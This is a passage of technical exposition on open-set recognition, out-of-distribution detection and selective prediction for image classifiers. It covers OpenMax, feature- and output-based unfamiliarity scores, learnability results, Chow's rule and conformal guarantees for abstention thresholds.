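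Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images with AlexNet, an early deep network trained on 1,000 classes. Of these images, 50,000 came from the known classes, 15,000 came from 360 unknown classes, and 15,000 were "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but networks label with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more than softmax with no threshold. It also did better than a 1-vs-Set machine trained on the same network's scores, with an F-measure of 0.595 against 0.407.

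The gain over a simple threshold is modest, about 4% of the images. Bendale and Boult explain that an unknown species of shark produces much the same pattern of class scores as a known one, so OpenMax will probably accept it. They prove that OpenMax limits open space risk, but only in the space of class scores. The unknown shark is close to known examples in that space, so OpenMax can still accept it despite the proof.

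### Prototypes, reconstructions and invented unknowns

Many later methods also try to enclose the known classes. Prototype methods learn one or more representative points for each class during training, and reject inputs that are far from all of them. This encourages the network to pack each class tightly, whereas OpenMax uses the arrangement that ordinary training produced. A variant learns "reciprocal points", which represent what a class is not, and accepts an input if it is far enough from one of them.

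Reconstruction methods train a network to compress an image and rebuild it. A network trained only on food should rebuild a pizza well and a face badly, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unknown class.

Other methods generate artificial examples of unknown classes. Some produce images that resemble the training images but belong to none of the known classes and then train the classifier to put them in an extra class. This gives the classifier training examples in open space, but the boundary it learns depends on which unknowns the generator produces.

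### Better classifiers also reject better

For years, papers on open-set recognition reported large improvements over the simplest method, a threshold on the highest softmax probability. Vaze and colleagues found that much of this improvement came from how well the classifier had been trained. On a set of small benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for rejecting unknown ones was 0.95. Across different kinds of network trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were not. Within a single family of networks, it was at least 0.99.

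A correlation like this could have many causes, so they also tested the effect of better training directly. They took the simplest method and changed only how its classifier was trained, training it for longer and on more varied versions of the images. On their hardest small benchmark, the AUROC rose from 0.577 to 0.827, above the 0.793 of the best specialised method. Better training raised the average AUROC over six benchmarks by 0.14, and using the highest raw score instead of the highest probability added another 0.02. When they gave a leading specialised method the same training, it had almost the same average as the simple one.

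Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate classifiers also tend to be better calibrated, so low confidence is a more reliable sign of a likely mistake. If unknown inputs tend to get low confidence, such a classifier will reject them more reliably. The argument is informal, since calibration concerns inputs like those in training. High accuracy is also far from sufficient for rejecting unknown inputs. Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet classifier got 79% of known images right, but its AUROC for separating known classes from similar unknown ones was only 0.73.

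### When the known classes are a list of names

Vision-language models seem to avoid the problem because they learn from a huge range of captioned images. To classify a photograph, such a model turns the image and a list of class names into points in a shared space and picks the name closest to the image. The user can change the list at any time without retraining the model.

However, the list brings back the closed-set assumption. Even a model that has learned from millions of faces will label a selfie "pizza", "sushi" or "salad" if those are the only names on the user's list. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, measured this by running six models on 50,000 ImageNet photographs twice, once with all 1,000 class names and once with the correct name removed. Every answer in the second run had to be wrong, so a good confidence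 score would have separated those answers from the correct ones in the first run.

None of the models' scores did this well. With CLIP, a widely used model, when the threshold was loose enough to keep 95% of the correct answers, only 46% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 38% without a threshold. The best model reached 58%, compared with 44% without a threshold. Even with that model, a threshold strict enough to make 95% of the accepted answers right rejected about nine in ten correct answers. This was a hard test, because removing the correct name from a list of 1,000 often leaves very similar ones.

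Miller and colleagues tried to improve rejection by lengthening the list of names, but adding names of related objects made both rejection and accuracy worse. They also added meaningless strings such as "braxl", so that images fitting none of the real names might be matched to these instead. With 2,500 of these strings, one model's wrong answers in the second run fell from 50,000 to about 23,000, but its accuracy in the first run fell from 77% to 68%. As with ordinary classifiers, the more accurate models were generally better at rejection. But among models that also locate objects within a picture, the one that performed best on known objects was the worst at rejecting unknown ones.

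These models date from 2023 or earlier. Newer ones recognise more, but the improvement has been uneven. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models released from 2021 to 2025 on 560 concepts, including recent inventions, fictional objects and culturally specific items. It counted a concept as recognised if the image matched its name more strongly than nearly all of 2,000 ordinary images matched any name in the set. On the harder images, the average recognition rate was 23% for models from 2021, 48% for 2022, 41% for 2023 and 52% for 2025, and no model reached 60%.

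Luo and colleagues measured recognition, not rejection, but their results show why "unknown" has become ambiguous. It can mean that a concept is missing from the user's list or that the model can't recognise it, and a concept can be unknown in one sense but not the other. The same ambiguity affects tests of rejection. Vaze and colleagues noticed that one network was unusually good at rejection for its accuracy, but it had seen some of the "unknown" classes in earlier training.

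### Near and far unknowns

Researchers often call unknown inputs "far" if they clearly differ from the known classes and "near" if they look similar. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) gives examples of far unknowns, such as photographs of textures shown to a system that knows dishes or pets. The table below compares AUROC for the two kinds. The first three rows come from Vaze and colleagues' classifiers, which used the highest raw score. The last row comes from *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose method is among the best measured so far for recognising species.

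| Known classes | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Bird species | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Aircraft models | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Central American insects | 0.96 | 0.99 |

In the insect test, the near unknowns were other species from the same region and the far ones were insects other than moths. The method, CUBE, draws a separate boundary for each known species, since an unknown moth usually resembles only a few of them. It learns these boundaries from photographs of auxiliary species outside the known set. For each photograph, training finds the known species it most resembles and raises an "exit" score for those species. CUBE then compares a new insect's exit score for a species with its ordinary score for that species.

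Most of the improvement came from having auxiliary species. Without them, the same network reached 0.929 on near unknowns. A general penalty for confident answers on auxiliary species raised this to 0.949, and the separate boundaries and other refinements raised it to 0.958. The method therefore works well partly because someone supplied examples from outside the known species, and its results may not carry over to tasks where nobody can guess what the unknowns will look like.

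A method with an AUROC above 0.95 can still make many mistakes. In another test with unknown insects from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, Tan and colleagues reached 0.961, but a threshold that correctly classified 95% of one group (known or unknown) misclassified 16% of the other.

### How tight to draw the boundary

Tightening the boundary keeps out more unknown classes but also rejects unusual members of known classes, such as the pencil sketch of a pizza. In OpenMax, one way to tighten it is to fit the Weibull curve to more of the largest distances. Bendale and Boult found that this caught more unknown and fooling images but also rejected more images of known classes. Using 20 distances gave the best overall balance.

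The right balance depends partly on how common unknown inputs are. Suppose one boundary rejects 5% of known inputs and accepts 30% of unknown ones, while a tighter boundary rejects 20% and accepts 10%. If 10 inputs in 1,000 are unknown, the tighter boundary prevents about two wrong answers but causes about 150 more abstentions on known inputs. If 500 are unknown, it prevents 100 wrong answers and causes 75 more abstentions. Designers can estimate these rates by holding some classes back from training, but the estimates become less reliable the less those classes resemble the unknown inputs that appear in use.

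Telling a model that it may abstain doesn't remove the trade-off between rejecting unknown classes and naming known ones. In *TerraIncognita*, Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues (2025) showed insect photographs to 12 general-purpose AI models, all now old, and told them to answer "Unknown" when uncertain. Claude 3 Opus abstained correctly on 88% of the photographs of rare or possibly undescribed species, but it also never named a species for the well-documented insects. GPT-4.1 named a species for 61% of the documented insects and abstained correctly on only 55% of the rare ones. The species it named were almost always wrong.

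### What counts as far

Every method in this section needs a way to measure distance, which the definition of open space risk doesn't provide. Bendale and Boult argue that distance should be measured between features, since two photographs of the same shark can differ in almost every pixel. They also note that the formula matters. A method that compares only the directions of two lists of features can treat an input as close to a class even when the input's feature values are far larger or smaller than those of the class.

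The features can matter even more. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained networks on images from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, a CLIP-style model also accepted 54% of the unknown images in four standard sets and 77% in two sets chosen to be difficult. DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, accepted 29% in the standard sets and only 9% in the difficult ones.

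Zhao and colleagues think the difference arises because captions describe an image only in general terms, so training on them does little to make a model preserve fine detail. The model may then represent an unknown species of bird the same way as a known one, in which case no boundary can separate them.

More training on the known classes does not necessarily help. When they trained DINOv2 further on ImageNet's classes, rejection got worse on three of the four standard sets. Such training favors features that separate the known classes from each other, and these may not be the ones that separate them from everything else. In an extreme case, if the tank classifier keeps only brightness, it would place a bicycle photographed in sunshine well within the Soviet tank class.

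## Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Retraining a classifier to reject unfamiliar inputs can be expensive and may make it less accurate on familiar ones. Many researchers therefore leave the trained network as it is and compute an unfamiliarity score from numbers it already produces. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists some basic requirements for such a method: it should be easy to apply to a trained model, need no retraining, and not harm performance on familiar inputs. The numbers can come from the network's output, which has one score per class, or from the features it computes just before the output.

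### Scores from the output

The simplest choice is the highest softmax probability:

s(x) = max_c P(class c | x)

A low softmax probability for the top class suggests an unfamiliar input. But softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores. Suppose one image gets class scores of 10, 4 and 2, and another gets 3, −3 and −5. The top class leads by the same margins, so softmax gives it 99.7% both times, even though the second image matches all three classes much more weakly.

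The energy score keeps this information. It combines the class scores v_c without dividing them by their total:

E(x) = log Σ_c e^(v_c)

(Some papers put a minus sign in front, so high energy means unfamiliar.) The first image gets an energy of about 10 and the second about 3. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, call the two kinds of evidence sharpness (how far the best class stands out from the others) and level (how strongly the image matches the classes in absolute terms). They prove that neither can generally be recovered from the other.

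### Scores from the features

A Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features h(x) are from the average features μ_c of the nearest class:

s(x) = −min_c (h(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies within classes and how the features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives a deviation more weight where the training examples vary little. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. Being 5 units from the class average adds 25 to the distance for the first feature and 0.25 for the second.

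A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the input's features to those of the kth closest training example. Because it doesn't use averages, it suits a class that forms several clusters, such as whole pizzas and single slices, whose average may resemble neither. However, the system has to store the features of its training examples and search them for every new input.

### Setting the threshold

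If higher scores mean less familiar inputs, the system abstains when the score s(x) is at least some threshold λ. Developers seldom know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like, so they usually set λ using familiar inputs that they kept out of training. With 1,000 of these inputs, for example, they can sort their scores from lowest to highest and place λ between the 950th and the 951st. The system will then reject about 5% of familiar inputs, as long as these keep coming from the same distribution.

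This procedure does not control how many unfamiliar inputs get through, so researchers measure that afterwards on test sets of such inputs. Papers report the miss rate, the share that a 95% threshold lets through, as FPR95.

A few odd examples among the familiar data can raise the threshold so much that many unfamiliar inputs pass. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) used a nearest-neighbour score with k = 50 and set the threshold so that 99% of the training images passed. The threshold was about 0.47 for photographs of colon tissue, but often about 1.78 for photographs of rocks, because that collection contained outliers such as a marble countertop. With the rock photographs, the method failed to flag 52.5% of other kinds of image. Setting the threshold so that 98% of the training images passed reduced this to 27.9%.

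Developers can also monitor scores over a stream of inputs. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports 800 tests of such monitoring. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every test, but 106 tests also had a false alarm, either before the inputs changed or in a comparison stream where they never changed. An alarm can prompt developers to investigate, but it does not identify which inputs the system should have refused.

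### What the scores measure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither kind of score measures whether an input came from a different source. An output score measures how uncertain the network is about which known label to give, and a feature score measures how unusual the features are. Uncertainty and unusual features often coincide with a different source, which is why the scores work at all, but in many cases they do not.

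A familiar input can have an uncertain label. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and so have more than one right label. Networks were much less certain about these photographs than about others, and the AUROC for separating them from unfamiliar images was only around 0.6. A network can also be certain about an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled actual trucks. Across 14 larger networks and three sets of unfamiliar images, using the highest softmax probability as the score gave an average miss rate of 66.5%.

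Some of these errors would not matter when a system is deciding whether to answer. Abstaining on a photograph with several right labels may be reasonable. Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It accepted as familiar about 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions, which they count as misses. But those pairs pose the same task with the same labels, so this is covariate shift, and users may well want the model to answer.

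Feature scores can fail even when a network classifies its known classes accurately. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of its test images correctly. But its training hadn't required it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

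To see how common this is, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from both familiar and unfamiliar examples, on the features of four ImageNet networks. No real detector could learn from the unfamiliar examples, yet even the oracle could not cleanly separate new examples of the two kinds on the harder test sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, meaning no score computed from the features could remove it. That is slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

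Another part of the error arises when the features contain the necessary information but the score gives too much weight to irrelevant features. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which features vary most, to familiar and unfamiliar images together. They kept whichever number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC, which improved the AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. For vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

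However, the right directions depended on which unfamiliar images the researchers wanted to detect. In one network, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes, improved detection of those images but significantly worsened detection of textures and of photographs of plants and animals. A developer who has only familiar examples cannot tell which directions will matter, because the examples, like those in the number puzzle, fit several answers about what makes an input different.

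A single score also doesn't show how an input is unfamiliar. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats each type of image corruption separately because they call for different responses. For example, removing noise might make a grainy photograph of a pizza recognizable, but it would not help with a selfie.

### Attempted repairs

Output and feature scores can fail on different inputs, so one obvious fix is to combine them. Li and colleagues added a Mahalanobis score to the highest softmax probability, which improved results for some networks on textures but gave no consistent advantage elsewhere. No combination can help when the network has no feature that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar inputs, because the network computes its class scores from those same features.

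Another approach uses an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Disagreement among the networks indicates epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which rule is right given limited data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* holds that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires accurate estimates of this uncertainty. Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulates, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. They demonstrated this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that represented uncertainty about its last layer. As the training set grew, its detection got worse and approached that of a classifier that didn't represent this uncertainty.

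This objection is less convincing for flexible learners. In the demonstration, only a linear layer was uncertain, and enough data can determine a linear layer's behaviour everywhere. A more flexible learner could keep several rules that give the same answers on every familiar input but different answers elsewhere, as the rows of the number puzzle do. Whether an ensemble keeps such rules depends on how its developers train it.

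Outlier exposure adds unfamiliar examples to the training data and teaches the network to be unsure about them. Training minimises

L = average CE(f(x), y) + α × average CE(f(x′), uniform)

where the first average is over familiar examples x with labels y, and the second is over outliers x′. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far the network's probabilities are from a target. The target for an outlier gives every class the same probability, and α sets how much the outliers count.

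Training on outliers can help with unfamiliar inputs of other kinds. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, trained a separate detector with food photographs as the outliers and report that it also detected unfamiliar images from other collections. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection for most test sets with new classes, though not for handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outliers. But outlier exposure also lowered accuracy on the known classes, and by over 10% when they appeared in a different form, such as with added noise. So a network trained to give low confidence on unfamiliar images may also do worse on the pencil sketch of a pizza.

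Adding an explicit "other" class had a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "other". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "other", but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

Larger models do better, but progress is slow. On ImageNet-OOD, the highest softmax probability had a miss rate of 77% with ResNet-50, a medium-sized network, and 56% with the largest version of DINOv2, which learned from internet-scale data. Even with this DINOv2 model's features, the oracle had an error of over 5%, and the best practical score did considerably worse.

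A generative model may seem better suited to the task because it estimates p(x), the probability density of familiar inputs, directly. But by Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar depend on the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and a model of familiar inputs supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0, unfamiliar ones follow a curve centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers treats −2 as exactly as strange as 2, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A terrible model, centred far to the left, treats every larger number as stranger and achieves about 0.92, the best possible. But choosing the terrible model requires knowing that the unfamiliar numbers will be on the right.

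Real generative models have the same problem. A diffusion model (a type of image generator) trained on ImageNet detected photographs of plants and animals as unfamiliar fairly well but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct textures accurately without having trained on them, so they did not seem unfamiliar.

### When detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) investigate mathematically when any method could succeed. A learner receives n labelled examples from a familiar distribution and none from the unfamiliar one. Later, a share α of its inputs is unfamiliar, and it must reject those while labelling the rest correctly. Detection is learnable if, as n grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error the available rules allow. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair of familiar and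 unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

Let R_in be a rule's error on familiar inputs and R_out its error on unfamiliar ones. A necessary condition for learnability is

min [(1 − α) R_in + α R_out] = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

for every α. In other words, it must be possible to do as well as possible on both kinds of input at the same time. This fails if the two distributions overlap and the available rules could handle either kind perfectly on its own. If the same image could come from either source, the better decision depends on how common each source is, which familiar examples do not reveal. Fang and colleagues therefore prove that detection is not learnable when any pair of distributions is possible, unless the available rules are trivial.

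Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the available rules have a finite VC dimension. VC dimension measures how flexible a set of rules is, and a finite value normally guarantees that ordinary classification is learnable. Detection remains unlearnable if every input has at least one available rule that rejects it and there is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept. Intuitively, a finite set of examples leaves gaps that either familiar or unfamiliar inputs could fill.

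The positive results need further restrictions. For fully connected neural networks and distributions that do not overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since each pixel has a limited number of values. But this guarantees little in practice, because a learner could satisfy the theorem by accepting only images it has already seen, and it would need an impossible number of examples before that became useful.

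If the number of possible familiar distributions is finite, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single rule can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error both on familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues call this the compatibility condition. They conclude that detection is possible when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style, and that one method should not be expected to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, so choosing a threshold is not the only source of difficulty.

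Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They let the number of examples required depend on the particular distributions. Ruling out overlap is still not enough to make detection learnable, but a minimum gap of τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is. Their learner accepts an input only if no unfamiliar distribution consistent with the examples could have produced it. With a gap of τ, it accepts everything within τ of a training example, which is equivalent to using a nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. Detection is also learnable when the distributions are sufficiently smooth and do not overlap. In both cases, if the familiar inputs occupy a region of limited size, the number of examples the learner needs has a fixed bound.

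A distance-based detector needs a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the space where it measures distance. Photographs of cats and dogs clearly differ, but the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks mapped them to almost the same region of its feature space. An unfamiliar input may therefore be detectable in principle but not with a particular network's features.

### How well the scores work in practice

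Scores nonetheless work well on many benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may have helpful properties, such as gaps, that the pessimistic theorems do not assume.

Some apparent failures also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) investigated a detector for unfamiliar documents whose AUROC was 0.326, far below chance. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, but the network had trained on memos, and they were among the examples that defined what was familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911, and the AUROC of a plain Mahalanobis score on the same test rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

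Correcting the test did not remove the problem that Li and colleagues describe. Across 19 corrected settings, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated the two with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those labels closed the gap. When the unfamiliar class was messages about Macintosh hardware, every such detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the classifier reached 0.88. The inputs therefore contained most of the information needed to tell them apart, but the detectors could not extract it from familiar data alone.

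The best score also depends on the network and the kind of unfamiliar input. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores. On convolutional networks, energy and the highest raw class score worked best when the unfamiliar images resembled the known classes, while scores based on the arrangement of features became more competitive as the images grew more different. Simple probability scores were best at catching ordinary mistakes on familiar images, which fits Li and colleagues' view that such scores measure uncertainty about the label.

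Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would work well on a network from the geometry of its features, without using any unfamiliar data. When they applied predictions learned from one convolutional architecture to another, the resulting shortlists contained better scores than random shortlists of the same size. But on vision transformers and a wider range of ImageNet networks, random shortlists did about as well.

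De la Jara and colleagues found similar reversals when they tested seven scores with CLIP on 17 familiar datasets. Every score had a miss rate above 80% on at least one dataset. For bird species, the miss rate was 23% with the highest softmax probability and 2% with the highest raw class score, which keeps the level. On ImageNet, sharpness was more useful than level. Satellite images did not match any class name sharply, so softmax scores performed close to chance.

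They accept an input only if its original score, level and sharpness are all high enough compared with those of familiar inputs. This method needs no unfamiliar examples, and it lowered the softmax score's average miss rate from 42.6% to 30.5%. The improvement is worthwhile, but the method still accepts almost a third of unfamiliar inputs.

If training on the familiar classes does not produce the necessary features, a network trained on more varied data might supply them. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues study networks trained on a single kind of image, such as X-rays. The features that mark an image as an X-ray are the same in every training example, so they do not help with diagnosis. The paper proves that a network that keeps only the information it needs for its task will discard these features entirely. Real networks keep some information they do not need, and the experiments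 do not directly measure how much is lost.

One two-stage method first filters images by applying a nearest-neighbour score to features from a DINOv2 model that has not been trained on the task. It then gives the images that pass a second score, using features from the task's own network. The table gives average miss rates over ten datasets.

| Method | New class, same kind of image | Different kind of image |
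|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, task network | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 filter, then task network | 64.3% | 2.5% |

Outside knowledge from DINOv2 nearly solved the problem of detecting foreign images but did not help detect new classes within a familiar kind of image. An unknown tissue type in a familiar kind of slide can't be told from normal input by its DINOv2 features, and the task network may lack the features needed to distinguish it.

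Outside knowledge can even make detection worse. One method that De la Jara and colleagues tested gives CLIP extra words, so that an unfamiliar image can match one of them instead of a known class. The extra words lowered the miss rate by 13.1 points on ImageNet but raised it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and by 38.4 points on handwritten digits. The method chose nearly the same words each time, and they were much less useful for digits than for ordinary photographs.

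All these figures concern inputs that nobody designed to fool the detector. A person who wants a system to accept an unfamiliar input can alter it so that it scores as familiar. Diers and Pigorsch cite earlier work showing that most detection methods handled such inputs poorly, and that including altered examples in training made detection more robust. A low miss rate on ordinary test images is therefore weak evidence that a system will abstain on inputs altered to fool it.

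## Selective prediction: choosing when to answer

If the aim is to avoid wrong answers, the decision to answer depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much worse a mistake would be than abstaining. An unfamiliarity score alone is not enough to make that decision.

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) point out in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that a perfect filter for unfamiliar inputs would still let through every mistake on familiar ones. If the filter also rejected known classes in a new form, it would throw away correct answers, such as the label for the pencil sketch of a pizza. They prefer to count all wrong answers together, whether the input was familiar, came from a new class, or showed a known class in a new form.

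### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the best policy in 1970 for a system that knows its chances of being right. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs c. If the system's best label for an input x is right with probability p(x), answering costs 1 − p(x) on average. Answering is at least as cheap as abstaining when

1 − p(x) ≤ c, which means p(x) ≥ 1 − c

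With c = 0.2, one mistake is as bad as five abstentions, so the system should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. If its probabilities of being right on three inputs are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.6, answering all three gives a total expected loss of 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.60. Abstaining on all three gives the same loss. Under Chow's rule, the system answers the first two and abstains on the third, which reduces the expected loss to 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.40.

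The cost c is often hard to set. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of a car's autopilot, where it is unclear how many needless handovers to the driver are as bad as one mistake. Designers can instead set a maximum error rate and have the system answer as many inputs as possible within it, or set the coverage and minimize the error rate.

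A more serious problem is that p(x) is the true probability of being right, which nobody knows, so designers usually substitute the network's highest softmax probability. If answers with a softmax probability of 80% are right only 60% of the time, their average loss is 0.4, twice the loss from abstaining. For a selfie, no food label is right, so p(x) is zero whatever the network outputs.

### The risk-coverage curve

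Even when softmax probabilities are wrong as numbers, they may still put inputs in a useful order. A risk-coverage curve shows how good the order is. It plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold loosens from answering almost nothing to answering everything. For the ten inputs of the hypothetical food classifier, taken from least to most strange, the curve has these points:

| Inputs answered | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
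|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 7 | 2 | 29% |
| 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 9 | 3 | 33% |
| 10 | 4 | 40% |

The area under the curve is the average of the last column, about 0.25. If the score had put all six correct answers before the four wrong ones, the area would have been 0.11. A random order would give 0.40 on average, the same as the error rate with no threshold. Researchers often rescale the area so that a perfect order scores 0 and a random one scores 1. Here that gives (0.25 − 0.11) / (0.40 − 0.11), or 0.48, about halfway between the two.

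The error rate can rise as the system becomes more cautious. Cutting back from five answers to three raises it from 20% to 33%, because the classifier's one error, the salad in the pizza box, looks less strange than two inputs it gets right. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if the answers it removes are never more accurate, on average, than the answers it keeps. This condition nearly restates the conclusion, but designers can check it on labelled data before they rely on a threshold.

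### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that gave a 2% error rate on a few hundred examples may have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure corrects for luck. The user supplies a trained classifier, m labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, a target error rate, and a small probability δ of failure. The procedure then searches for a threshold:

1. Sort the examples by confidence and try a threshold near the middle.
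2. Count the n examples that pass and the k that the classifier gets wrong.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate at this threshold.
4. If b is below the target, try a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. Repeat about log₂ m times.

The bound b is the solution of

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer mistakes if the true error rate were b. Dividing δ by the number of steps allows for the fact that the search tries several thresholds and could get lucky on any of them.

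Suppose m is 5,000 and δ is 0.001. If none of the examples that pass a threshold is wrong, b is about 0.9% when 1,000 pass and about 9% when only 100 pass, so a small sample with no errors gives only a weak guarantee.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv used a network that got about 6.5% of images wrong. With a target error rate of 1% and δ = 0.001, the procedure chose a threshold that answered 79% of new test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96% and got 4.9% wrong. On ImageNet, they could guarantee a 2% error rate while answering almost 60% of images, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five.

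The procedure works with any confidence score. But if the score ranks inputs badly, there may be no threshold that meets the target, and the bound the procedure reports can be far above the target.

Conformal risk control offers a guarantee of a different kind. It applies to any loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. The designers take n calibration examples and choose the least cautious setting λ for which

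(total loss at λ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding 1 counts the next input's unknown loss as the largest possible. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the expected loss on that input is then at most α. For example, suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention. With 999 calibration examples and α = 5%, the designers can accept up to 49 wrong answers.

This controls wrong answers as a share of all inputs. A system that answers half its inputs could meet the 5% limit while getting 10% of its answers wrong. Selective risk itself does not satisfy the theorem's condition, since it can rise as the threshold tightens, as it did for the food classifier. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, repairs the guarantee by measuring how much the threshold depends on any single example. Let K be the largest number of places that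 the threshold moves in the ranked list when one example drops out. If the designers choose the loosest threshold with an error rate of at most α on the calibration examples, an answer is right with probability at least

1 − α − 2 max(α, 1 − α) E[K] / (n + 1)

where E[K] is the average of K. With α = 5%, 999 examples and an average K of 3, the correction is about 0.6 percentage points, so the guaranteed accuracy is 94.4% instead of 95%. Angelopoulos expects K to be small when the score ranks inputs reasonably well.

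The conformal guarantees hold on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a bad threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure limits the chance of that to δ.

### When deployment differs from calibration

All these guarantees assume that the calibration examples resemble the inputs in use. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee requires that both be drawn independently from one distribution. The conformal theorem, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states it, requires only that the calibration examples and the new input be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable, so the new input is no more likely than any calibration example to be the most unusual.

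This assumption is easy to violate by accident. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, used many measurements from each jet engine to predict how long it would keep running. Each prediction was an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. When they calibrated the simplest conformal method on engines that the model had not trained on, its intervals contained the true value 96% of the time on new engines. When they picked calibration measurements at random, so that the same engine could appear in both training and calibration, this fell to 90%. The model's errors were smaller on engines it had trained on, so calibrating on them made the intervals too narrow for new engines.

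Real shifts can raise the error rate much more. Suppose designers calibrate a classifier to a 5% error rate. It answers 800 familiar inputs and gets 40 wrong, matching that rate. Then 200 inputs from a new class arrive. The classifier abstains on 80 of them, but 120 pass the threshold, and all 120 answers are wrong. The total is now 160 errors in 920 answers, an error rate of 17.4%. The theorem does not cover the new inputs, so this result does not contradict it.

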